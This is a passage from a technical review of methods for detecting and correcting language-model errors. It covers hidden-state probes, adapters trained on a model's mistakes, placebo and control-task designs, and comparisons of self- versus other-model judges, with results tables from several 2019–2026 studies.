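Kishore argues that the module preserves the model's abilities because the base weights are frozen. But the layer-7 version collapsed even though its base was frozen too, which contradicts this, although that result comes from a single run whose logs no longer exist. An earlier version, described in eulogik's *Prajna CRN*, also kept the base frozen and added corrections at four layers. It predicted text like its training data far better than the base model did, but it did about three times worse on ordinary text and no better on MMLU or BoolQ. Freezing the base guarantees that a user can recover the original model by removing the adapter, as with a LoRA, but the adapter can still make the model's answers worse while it is on.

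Kishore also calls the KL penalty critical, because the exam score fell to 35.0% when its weight was reduced from 0.1 to 0.01. But the same run also doubled the module's internal width and quadrupled the preference training, so the weaker penalty may not have caused the drop, as Kishore acknowledges. The MMLU score was 62.5% in both runs, which gives no sign that the stronger penalty protected the model's knowledge.

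### Correction or recall

All 60 exam questions appear word for word in the training data, and the reworded versions are nearly identical to the originals. The exam therefore measures how well each adapter recalls answers from its training. eulogik's *Prajna-V2* describes another earlier version, which scored 60 out of 60 by looking up each question in a table of stored answers, but only 24 without the table. That version's training data included each exam question 100 times.

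A lookup table that stored the exam's answers and passed every other question to the base model would get a perfect exam score and lose nothing on MMLU. It would beat both the module and the LoRA in Kishore's comparison, but it couldn't correct any new errors. To show that an adapter can do more than a lookup table, the exam would need questions whose answers the adapter hadn't trained on.

Some of the 53 errors may not have been gaps in knowledge. The sample questions include the capital of Australia, which a model that scores 62.5% on MMLU can very probably answer correctly. The reference answer to "The room feels stuffy and warm" is "open a window", and a sensible reply worded differently would count as wrong. Part of both adapters' gain may therefore come from learning the expected form of an answer.

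### Real and mismatched error messages

An adapter trained on a model's mistakes may improve for reasons unrelated to those mistakes, such as learning the format of the answers or getting extra training on similar problems. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested for this by training two LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, with 1,964 examples each. The first adapter's examples paired each task with a real error from a failed attempt at it. The second adapter, a placebo, was trained on the same errors, reassigned so that no error was paired with the task it came from. The mix of error types and the training settings were identical.

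The test used 40 programming tasks that the model found difficult. Each version had four attempts per task. The first two came without feedback, and the last two followed a failed program and its actual errors. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed the public tests:

| Adapter | Solved within two attempts | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 |
| Trained on real errors | 6 | 8 |
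| Trained on mismatched errors | 8 | 10 |

The adapter trained on real errors did no better than the unmodified model or the placebo. Feedback in the last two attempts added two tasks for each of the three, so neither adapter made the model better at using feedback. Training loss had fallen by more than 99% for both adapters, so a low training loss is no evidence that an adapter has learned anything useful from the errors.

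This null result leaves open whether the content of errors is useful. The real-error and placebo adapters differed on only four tasks, and even if all four had favoured the real errors, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.0625. İşcan says that the results are not evidence of equivalence. The study also stopped at the public tests, because the plan was to run the hidden ones only if the real-error adapter passed the first stage.

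The paper also offers a more general rule for testing claims of this kind. An adapter must outperform both the unmodified model and a placebo that has the same form but the wrong content. If it outperforms only the unmodified model, the gain may come from the format or the extra training.

Other experiments did find that content matters. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, put the errors into the prompt without training the models. Across 290 hard cases, three small models solved 15 more cases, net, when shown the failed program with its real test results than when shown it with generic text of the same shape. But with the real results they solved 26 in total, the same number as when they started again without the failed program. They did worse when shown the failed program alone than when they started again, so the real test results may only have offset the harm of seeing the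 bad code.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, to use such feedback. The models trained on about 12,700 competition problems, with a reward for passing all the tests within three attempts. The 70B model's success rate rose from 27.5% to 40.1%. Both trained models became much worse at repairing their programs when the feedback was replaced with results from an unrelated problem, so they did use its content. İşcan's null result may therefore be specific to a small model, a small dataset or training on fixed examples.

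Kishore's module passes the first part of İşcan's rule easily, with 32 correct answers against 7, but has not been tested on the second. Its supervised stage uses only correct answers, so the base model's mistakes enter only in the preference stage. A suitable placebo would pair each question in that stage with the wrong answer to a different question. The layer-7 version answered 30 of the 60 exam questions correctly both before and after the preference stage, which gives a rough indication of what to expect.

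## Whether a model's own hidden states beat another model's

İşcan's placebo showed that an adapter can improve without learning from the specific errors in its training data. A detector can likewise score well without using anything specific to the model whose hidden states it reads. It may have learned which questions are hard for every model, or how to check an answer against facts that many models know.

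Researchers can test whether a base model's hidden states contain information about its errors that another model's states lack. They train one detector on the base model's hidden states and another on a second model's hidden states for the same text. Both detectors learn from the same labels, which record whether the base model's answers were right. If the base model's states do contain extra information, the detector trained on them should predict the errors more accurately.

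The result is also hard to interpret unless the two models are about equally capable. The more capable model may score higher because it can answer more of the questions correctly, which may be why Mistral 7B outscored Llama 2 7B on Llama's own answers. Likewise, a base model may outscore a less capable outside model without having any privileged knowledge.

### Two large models judge each other

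Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the comparison with Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered MMLU questions in free text, and a third model with access to the reference answers graded the responses. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA, on about 10,000 graded responses, to judge either its own correctness or the other model's. The score is the probability the judge gives to "yes" when asked whether the response is correct. Unlike a probe on a frozen model, fine-tuning could bring out any useful private signal a model has about its own correctness.

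In a second version, the judge saw only the question and had to predict whether the named model would get it right. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Judge | Qwen's correctness, question only | Llama's correctness, question only | Qwen's correctness, with response | Llama's correctness, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

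When shown the response, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, with 84.4% of its verdicts correct against 80.7% of Llama's. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a judge that labeled every answer correct would have scored almost as well as Llama.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly. Hiding the response removes most of that advantage, because Qwen then has no answer to check. With the response hidden, the two models predicted Llama's success about equally well. The paper emphasises their accuracies, 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama, but the AUROCs are more informative because always predicting success would be at least as accurate.

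Qwen has the higher AUROC in every column, which suggests a general advantage. Averaging the two models' leads on their own answers cancels out that advantage. With only the question, Qwen leads by 0.031 on its own answers and Llama trails by 0.006 on its own, for an average self-advantage of about 0.01. With the response included, Qwen leads by 0.054 and Llama trails by 0.087, for an average of about −0.02. Neither average suggests much privileged knowledge.

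Xiao and colleagues found a similar result without fine-tuning when they had five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters judge their own and one another's answers. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of all five, with AUROCs ranging from 0.794 on its own answers to 0.844 on Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B reached only 0.633 on its own answers.

### One judge trained on eight models' records

If judging is a general skill, training a judge on many models' mistakes should improve it. Xiao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on the graded responses of eight models, from Qwen2.5 3B to Qwen2.5 72B, to produce what they call a generalized correctness model. Each training example contains a question, the name of the model that answered it, the full response and the label. They compared this model with eight specific judges, also built on Qwen3 8B, each trained on one model's responses.

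On held-out MMLU questions, averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| Judge | Accuracy of verdicts | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the one model it judges | 80.7% | 0.825 | 2.6% |
| Trained on all eight models | 82.9% | 0.866 | 2.4% |

The general judge had higher accuracy and AUROC than the specific judge for all eight models. Qwen3 8B is the most relevant case because its specific judge is a model trained to assess its own answers. That judge reached an AUROC of 0.835, and adding the other seven models' records raised this to 0.867.

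Part of the gain comes from more training, since the general judge saw eight times as many labelled responses. When both kinds of judge trained until they stopped improving, the general judge's lead on Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. The specific judge still had fewer distinct examples, so even the remaining lead may reflect the quantity of data more than its variety.

The judge learned little that was specific to each model. In a version given only the chosen answer letter, removing the model's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The general judge reached an AUROC of 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training, compared with 0.853 for a judge trained on that model's responses. New kinds of questions affected the judge's calibration more than its ranking. On TriviaQA, the judge trained on MMLU matched one trained on TriviaQA in AUROC, but its calibration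 error was 10.5%, compared with 2.3% for the other judge. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 3.1%.

For building a detector, these results favour a capable judge trained on plenty of graded answers over the model that wrote the answer. They don't rule out privileged knowledge, because an outside judge's extra knowledge could outweigh a small private signal in the model that wrote the answer.

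### How agreement can hide a private signal

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such a signal with frozen probes. They describe the hidden state of a question as having two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The symbol ⊕ means the parts are combined. The public part covers what any model can take from the question, such as its subject and the names in it. The private part covers the state of one model, such as whether it has recalled the fact. The equation is a way of thinking about the problem. Ashuach and colleagues infer the private part from the difference between a model's own probe and the best probe on another model, because no step in the experiment separates the two parts.

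The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which are similar in size. Each answered questions from three factual datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems). HotpotQA normally comes with supporting paragraphs, but the models answered without them. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the question, taken at every fifth layer before the model began its answer. The main results average the AUROC over those layers. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters provided another outside source of representations.

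On the full test sets, a probe on a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage over probes on other models' hidden states. On factual questions, only Gemma's own probe did better than the others. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors, so its lead probably reflects better representations of the questions in general. In mathematics, no model's own probe had an advantage.

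But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose a predictor uses model B's hidden states to tell perfectly whether B will answer a factual question correctly, but has no information about model A. If we use its predictions for A instead, they will be right on the roughly 80% of questions where the models agree and wrong on all the others.

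Now suppose that a reader of A's own hidden states is right on 75% of each group. Overall, it gets 75 questions right and the other reader gets 80, even though only the first has any information about A in particular. On the 20 disagreements, it gets 15 right and the other gets none, so a test on all the questions would hide the private signal in A.

Other experiments confirm that models have much in common here. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares how well a model's correctness is predicted by its own confidence, taken from 20 samples, and by the average of 20 models' yes-or-no confidence judgements. The average predicted better in all but one case, where the two were nearly equal. Some of that advantage may come from averaging out the quirks of individual models.

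Probes on different models also make many of the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes on 15 models to judge fixed true and false claims. If two probes wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

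The average correlation between the probes' errors was 0.28. Two probes that each accept 20% of false claims would jointly accept 4% if their errors were independent, but 8.5% at that correlation. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but had little effect on the share of false claims that both probes accepted. A second model's probe is therefore not a fully independent check, even if it is as accurate as the first.

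### The questions on which models disagree

To remove the effect of agreement, Ashuach and colleagues compared each pair of models only on questions that one answered correctly and the other didn't. These disagreement subsets had roughly 1,600 to 2,300 questions for TriviaQA but only 142 to 216 for GSM1K.

They trained the probes on all the questions and applied the restriction only in testing. Training only on the disagreements would have made the comparison invalid, because on those questions A is right exactly when B is wrong. In the example, the probe on B's hidden states could score 20 out of 20 on A just by reversing its verdicts, still without any information specific to A.

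On the disagreements, each of the three models' own probes beat the outside probes on all three factual datasets, and all nine differences were statistically significant. There was no such advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3 32B added, both as a model to predict and as an outside reader. The table gives the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another language model:

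| Model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On Mintaka, the advantage was less consistent in this larger test. It was significant only for Llama 3.1 8B and disappeared for Qwen3 32B.

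The paper gives the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

(own − outside) / (1 − outside)

If the outside probe scores 0.50 and the model's own probe scores 0.525, the result is 0.025 / 0.50, or 5%. The significant advantages in the larger test are only 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC.

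The absolute scores are also low. The reported differences and percentages imply that probes on the three smaller models' own hidden states scored between about 0.50 and 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with about 0.75 on all TriviaQA questions. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging across layers raises the largest advantage to 0.081, but the scores stay below 0.6. The probes can detect a private signal over thousands of questions, but their predictions on individual questions are only slightly better than chance.

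Even this small advantage may overstate what the model's own states add. The outside probe is trained on all the questions, and on most of them the two models are either both right or both wrong. It can therefore do well in training by predicting whether the model it reads is right, but that prediction is always wrong for the other model on the disagreements, where only one of the two is right. The model's own probe could win partly because the outside probe is misled in this way. Ashuach and colleagues reject the idea that disagreements are simply harder, since that should hurt both probes equally, but their argument doesn't rule out a bias that hurts the outside probe. The outside probes scored close to 0.5, so they weren't badly misled, but even a slight bias could produce an advantage of 0.02.

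This would still be evidence of some private information, because an outside probe can be misled in this way only if the outside model's hidden states carry a signal of that model's own success. The finding that hidden states contain model-specific information about factual success is therefore better supported than the estimate of how much they contain.

A service can't filter for the disagreement subset, because finding it requires knowing which answers are correct. On ordinary questions, a probe on another model did about as well as a probe on the model's own hidden states.

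### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025; cited by Ashuach and colleagues as Chi et al.) offer a possible explanation for why a private signal appears for facts but not for mathematics. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, they argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, not whether the result is true.

Their example is Barack Obama and Chicago. A model trained on text that often mentions the two names together may correctly complete a sentence about where Obama studied with "Chicago". The same association may lead it to output the false statement that he was born there. The model recalls the association in both cases. If it has learned nothing about a person and outputs "Portland" as a guess, it has no association to recall.

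Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They then blocked the attention from the person's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as an *associated* error if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and as an *unassociated* error otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

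They trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

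A probe detects a model's guesses about unfamiliar people very well, but it detects the model's confident confusions about familiar people poorly. Even the number of monthly visits to a person's Wikipedia page is enough to detect the guesses well, without any access to the model.

Fine-tuning had the same difficulty. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors. LoRA can change the hidden states, so the difficulty isn't only due to probes being restricted to a frozen model's states.

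Hidden states seem to retain some information about correctness, so the claim that they reflect recall *instead of* truth is a little too strong. The probe scores 0.69 on associated errors, well above chance, while answer probability and popularity do no better than guessing. Testing on associated errors also made the task harder, because by definition these errors depend on the name as strongly as correct answers do. They made up 16% of Llama's errors, but the share is higher for famous people, whom users probably ask about more often.

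The recall account fits the split between facts and mathematics. Whether a model has stored a person's birth date depends on its training data and what it retained, so another model can only estimate this from how well known the person is. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any capable model can detect. The recall account also fits the layers where the signal appears. Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage on facts in the early layers, but from about layer 10 to 15 onwards the advantage was reliable and kept growing. Cheang and colleagues found that information about the subject reached the last token in the middle layers.

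Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, and trained a probe on the model's hidden states for that list. On the factual datasets, this probe kept between 54% and 75% of the original probe's advantage over chance. Much of the signal there therefore comes from familiarity with the things a question mentions rather than from what it asks about them. On GSM1K, the probe trained on lists did no better than chance.

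If the private signal is mainly about recall, it should be weakest on associated errors, where the model recalls something and gets it wrong. Repeating the comparison between models on those errors alone would test this.

A probe may also be reading the model's opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected correct answers that a model confidently rejected when asked about them afterwards, and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. The probe direction was the average hidden state of correct answers minus that of wrong answers. For each of four models, Lu fitted the direction on mathematics and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the probe ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones.

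These conflicts are a selected group, like the disagreements between models, so the result doesn't mean the probe fails on ordinary answers. A model's judgment of an answer is usually right, so a probe that follows it can have a good AUROC. But the probe will miss wrong answers that the model judges correct, and users most need a detector for those errors.

### Before and after the answer

The probes in *Masked by Consensus* read only the question, so they test whether a model's hidden states predict that it will fail. Detecting an error in a finished answer is a different task.

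This may account for part of the split between facts and mathematics. The factual answers had at most 32 tokens, and the model may have recalled the fact, or failed to, by the end of the question. The mathematical solutions could run to 2,048 tokens. A slip halfway through a solution depends on computation that happens after the probe is applied, so the hidden state at the end of the question can hold little trace of it. The null result in mathematics therefore applies to forecasts of success made before the model starts its solution, and private signals could still arise as it works.

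Experiments on finished text have not found a clear advantage to using the hidden states of the model that generated it, but they covered factual text, not mathematics. Obeso and colleagues' token-level detectors lost only a little accuracy on other models' responses. Gupta and Buscaldi got about equal results from Mistral 7B's own states and those of the smaller SmolLM2.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden states of a separate frozen model, not those of the model that wrote the response. The frozen model read source passages, a question and the finished response, and the probe used the average of its middle-layer states over the response. The labels came from people who had marked statements that the passages did not support. With four different reading models, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 on text from six writing models.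 Leaving a writing model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by about 0.02.

The hidden states were much more useful for detecting errors than the reading models' own answers. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four models whether the response contained anything unsupported, the AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728. A model's states can thus hold information that is missing from its answers, even about text that another model wrote. However, everything needed to find these errors is in the passages and the response, so a model that didn't write the response is at no disadvantage. A wrong birth date given from memory is harder for such a model to detect, because it must have learned the date or recognise that the writer was guessing.

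### Private to one model, or shared by similar ones

Even if a model's own hidden states clearly beat another model's at detecting its errors, that would not show how private the information is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Critics replied that models predict similar models best, and that every model is most similar to itself. After accounting for similarity, they found no further advantage for self-prediction.

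The same objection applies to *Masked by Consensus*. Its three main models come from different developers, so they have probably learned different facts. A model trained on nearly the same data as Llama 3.1 8B might get the same birth dates right and wrong, and a probe on its hidden states might then predict Llama's errors as well as Llama's own probe does. In that case, the information would be shared within a family of models rather than private to one. Testing this would require comparing each model's probe with probes on close relatives, such as another version of the same model.

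Studies of behaviour other than correctness disagree about whether models have such an advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about the other's. The outside model predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) did find an advantage, using written explanations. A model's explanation of its answer helped more in predicting its behaviour than an explanation by a model from another family that gave the same answer, even a stronger one. Reasoning models may have gained from access to their own reasoning traces, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce them.

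## Controls for question difficulty, visible text, labels and probe capacity

Comparing models shows whether a detector needs the base model's own hidden states, but not what the detector has learned. It may only recognise hard questions, or the errors may be obvious from the text. The labels may measure something other than correctness, or the detector may have enough parameters to learn the task from its labels alone. Each possibility needs a separate control, because a detector can pass one control and fail another.

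### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. The probes read hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, and a linear probe labeled 97.2% of words correctly. It could do this either because ELMo's hidden states encode parts of speech or because the probe learned them from its training labels.

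To separate these explanations, they built a *control task* with the same 45 labels. Each word in the vocabulary got one random label and kept it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

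selectivity = 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

A small network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a difference (selectivity) of 4.5 points. It scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the meaningless ones. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's about what ELMo encodes.

Cutting the network to 10 hidden units left its accuracy on the real task at 97.2% and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not reliably help. Anyone training a read-only adapter can likewise shrink it until its score starts to fall. But a larger probe sometimes extracts more information. In predicting grammatical links between words, the best restricted network reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the simplest type of probe.

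### An objection to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, by resetting its weights to random values and repeating the experiment. They used two probes and a *trained prefix*, which is a set of 200 learned vectors placed before the text. The prefix leaves GPT-2's weights alone but changes the hidden states of the tokens that follow it. These are the accuracies in per cent:

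| Method | Real labels, GPT-2 | Random labels, GPT-2 | Real labels, reset GPT-2 | Random labels, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Small network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Resetting GPT-2 lowered accuracy on random labels for all three methods, so that accuracy depends on more than the probe. A trained GPT-2 seems to make individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

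The two controls also rank the methods in opposite orders. The prefix has the worst selectivity, with a difference of only 19.8 points between real and random labels. But on the reset GPT-2, it barely beats always guessing the most common label (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

The objection limits what selectivity can show, but Hewitt and Liang had already used selectivity's dependence on the hidden states to compare layers. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word. Selectivity is best treated as a property of the probe and the hidden states together, so a low value doesn't by itself show that the probe is too large.

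### Control labels for error detectors

Control tasks for error detection need a different design from those for part-of-speech tagging, where the same words appear in training and testing, so memorised labels are useful. Researchers usually test error detectors on new questions. If every question had its own random label, nothing learned in training would carry over, and even a very large adapter would score about 0.5. The random labels therefore have to depend on something that recurs across training and test questions, such as a topic or a position in the text.

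Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used position as a control. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 25 tasks, then copied single hidden states from the reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled a state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. These labels describe the effect of copying a state, not whether the model's own answer was correct.

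Linear probes separated the two kinds of state with average AUROCs of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. But states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the real labels among all the states at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between a state and its label. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. The mean selectivity, which is the AUROC with real labels minus the AUROC with shuffled labels, was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

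This rules out position as the main explanation, but not question difficulty. The shuffling mixes states from different questions, and some questions probably have many more recovering states than others. A probe that only detected which question a state came from would do well on the real labels but not on the shuffled ones, so its selectivity would be high. Comparing recovering and failed states from the same question would rule this out.

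Shuffled-label controls are useful even when the chance rate seems obvious. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studies Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. One experiment trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, a task with a chance rate of 28%. Probes trained on shuffled labels picked correctly 33% to 42% of the time, for reasons the paper could not identify. At layer 8 on the first pass, the probe trained on real labels scored 40%, which is 12 percentage points above chance but only 6 above its shuffled-label control.

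### Predicting errors from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three shortcuts in common test sets that let a detector predict errors from the question alone:

- **Incomplete answer keys.** A question about Daniel Bernoulli's field accepts only "physics", although other answers are also correct. The detector learns that questions of this kind tend to count as wrong.
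- **Subject.** If a model is good at science and bad at history, recognising a history question is enough to predict an error.
- **Question type.** A model that guesses between two options is right about half the time, while a guess at an open question is nearly always wrong.

They measure the combined effect with the *approximate question-side effect*, or AQE. A classifier reads Sentence-BERT's vector for each question and learns to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. Sentence-BERT has only 22.7 million parameters, so it knows few facts and has no access to Llama's hidden states. The AQE is this classifier's score. Seo and colleagues estimate what the hidden states add by subtraction:

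model-side contribution ≈ score of a probe on Llama's hidden states − AQE

The table gives AUROCs for three question sets. ParaRel and Mintaka questions call for short facts, and Explain questions call for longer answers. For "new subjects", the training and test questions cover different subjects. The Mintaka figures exclude questions with two options. The last column is (probe − AQE) / (1 − AQE), the formula used in the comparison between models.

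| Test | AQE | Probe | Difference | Share of the remaining distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 | 35% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 | 30% |
| Mintaka, same subjects | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Mintaka, new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Explain, same subjects | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 | 17% |

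On ParaRel, a probe detects errors with an AUROC of 0.888. Predicting errors from the question alone reaches 0.826 and so achieves 84% of the probe's improvement over guessing. Both scores fall sharply when the subjects change.

Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are removed, because the difference on ParaRel doubles. A simpler explanation is that an AQE of 0.826 leaves little room for improvement. The hidden states' contribution barely changes as a share of the possible improvement, and on Explain that share falls.

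The subtraction can make the difference too large or too small. Sentence-BERT probably doesn't capture how well known each person or place is, which a larger outside model could. Part of the difference may therefore come from general knowledge about the question, and the previous section's outside models did remove most of the advantage on ordinary questions. The difference can also be too small, because if a probe detects that Llama has failed to recall a fact and the subject of the question predicts the same failure, the subtraction counts that overlap entirely as information from the question.

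A much simpler detector scored higher than the probe on new subjects. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and used the probabilities it gave to its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this detector scored 0.731 with new subjects, where the probe scored 0.703, but only 0.692 with familiar ones, far below the probe. These few probabilities contain almost no information about a question's subject, so the detector can't learn which subjects are hard.

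### How much hidden states add depends on the model

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares probes with classifiers that use the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. If a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training ended, a probe can predict errors by recognising recent dates. The paper's 784-question test set, ConfabQA, therefore includes obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won a particular acting award in 1968.

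For Qwen3 1.7B, the hidden-state probe predicted which answers were correct 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest of these classifiers. It did 3.0 points better on questions about earlier events and 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions. All three differences are within the variation between test splits. Hidden states might seem to add almost nothing if judged on this model and test set alone.

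Results on two other sets of factual questions show why that would be too broad. These tests used equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, and the table gives the probe's lead in accuracy over the best question-based classifier:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.8 points | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

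Size doesn't explain Llama's lead, since the larger Qwen model gained little. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, and refusals counted as incorrect, so its probe might have been predicting refusals. But with refusals excluded, the lead was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. The paper suggests that Llama's training is responsible, because Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had answered confidently and wrongly. This is plausible but untested, and the two families differ in many other ways.

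The classifiers it beat were also fairly simple. A word-frequency model can't learn how famous a question's subject is from a few hundred questions, so some of the 25 points could reflect the subject's fame.

### Two answers to the same question

The looped-model study's early-warning probe reads the first 48 tokens of Ouro's reasoning on logic problems, before the model states an answer. In the first experiment, the probe scored 0.758 and token probabilities scored 0.515, so the hidden states appeared to add a lot.

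A second experiment used 1,164 new problems and a stronger baseline. It combined the token probabilities with six facts about each problem: the length of the prompt, the depth of the proof, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The last of these wouldn't be available in real use, but the hidden states contain some information about it, so the baseline needs it for a fair comparison. The AUROCs were:

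| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states do no better than the baseline, but adding them to the baseline raises the score by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This gain suggests that the two inputs don't hold the same information, even though their separate scores are equal. The test data contain only 59 wrong answers, which is too few to settle this.

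Compressing hidden states and surface features together can leave the surface features with almost no weight. This happened in earlier versions of the paper, which compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of surface features, so the "combined" detector was in effect a hidden-state detector. The corrected version compresses only the hidden states and then adds the surface features.

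The study also compared correct and wrong answers to the same question, which holds question difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of the 73 test pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline.

The visible text also contained this signal. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the question and the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. Timing may explain why both the probe and this classifier worked. In 78% of a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the response than the correct one did. The probe chose correctly in 76% of these pairs and in only 52% of the others. Perhaps the model sometimes moves quickly to a wrong answer, and its first words already reflect this.

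The result did not clearly extend to other settings. The probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs on another version of Ouro, both compatible with chance. The GSM8K test is more informative because the text up to the cut in the Ouro test contained little reasoning.

### Errors that are visible in the answer

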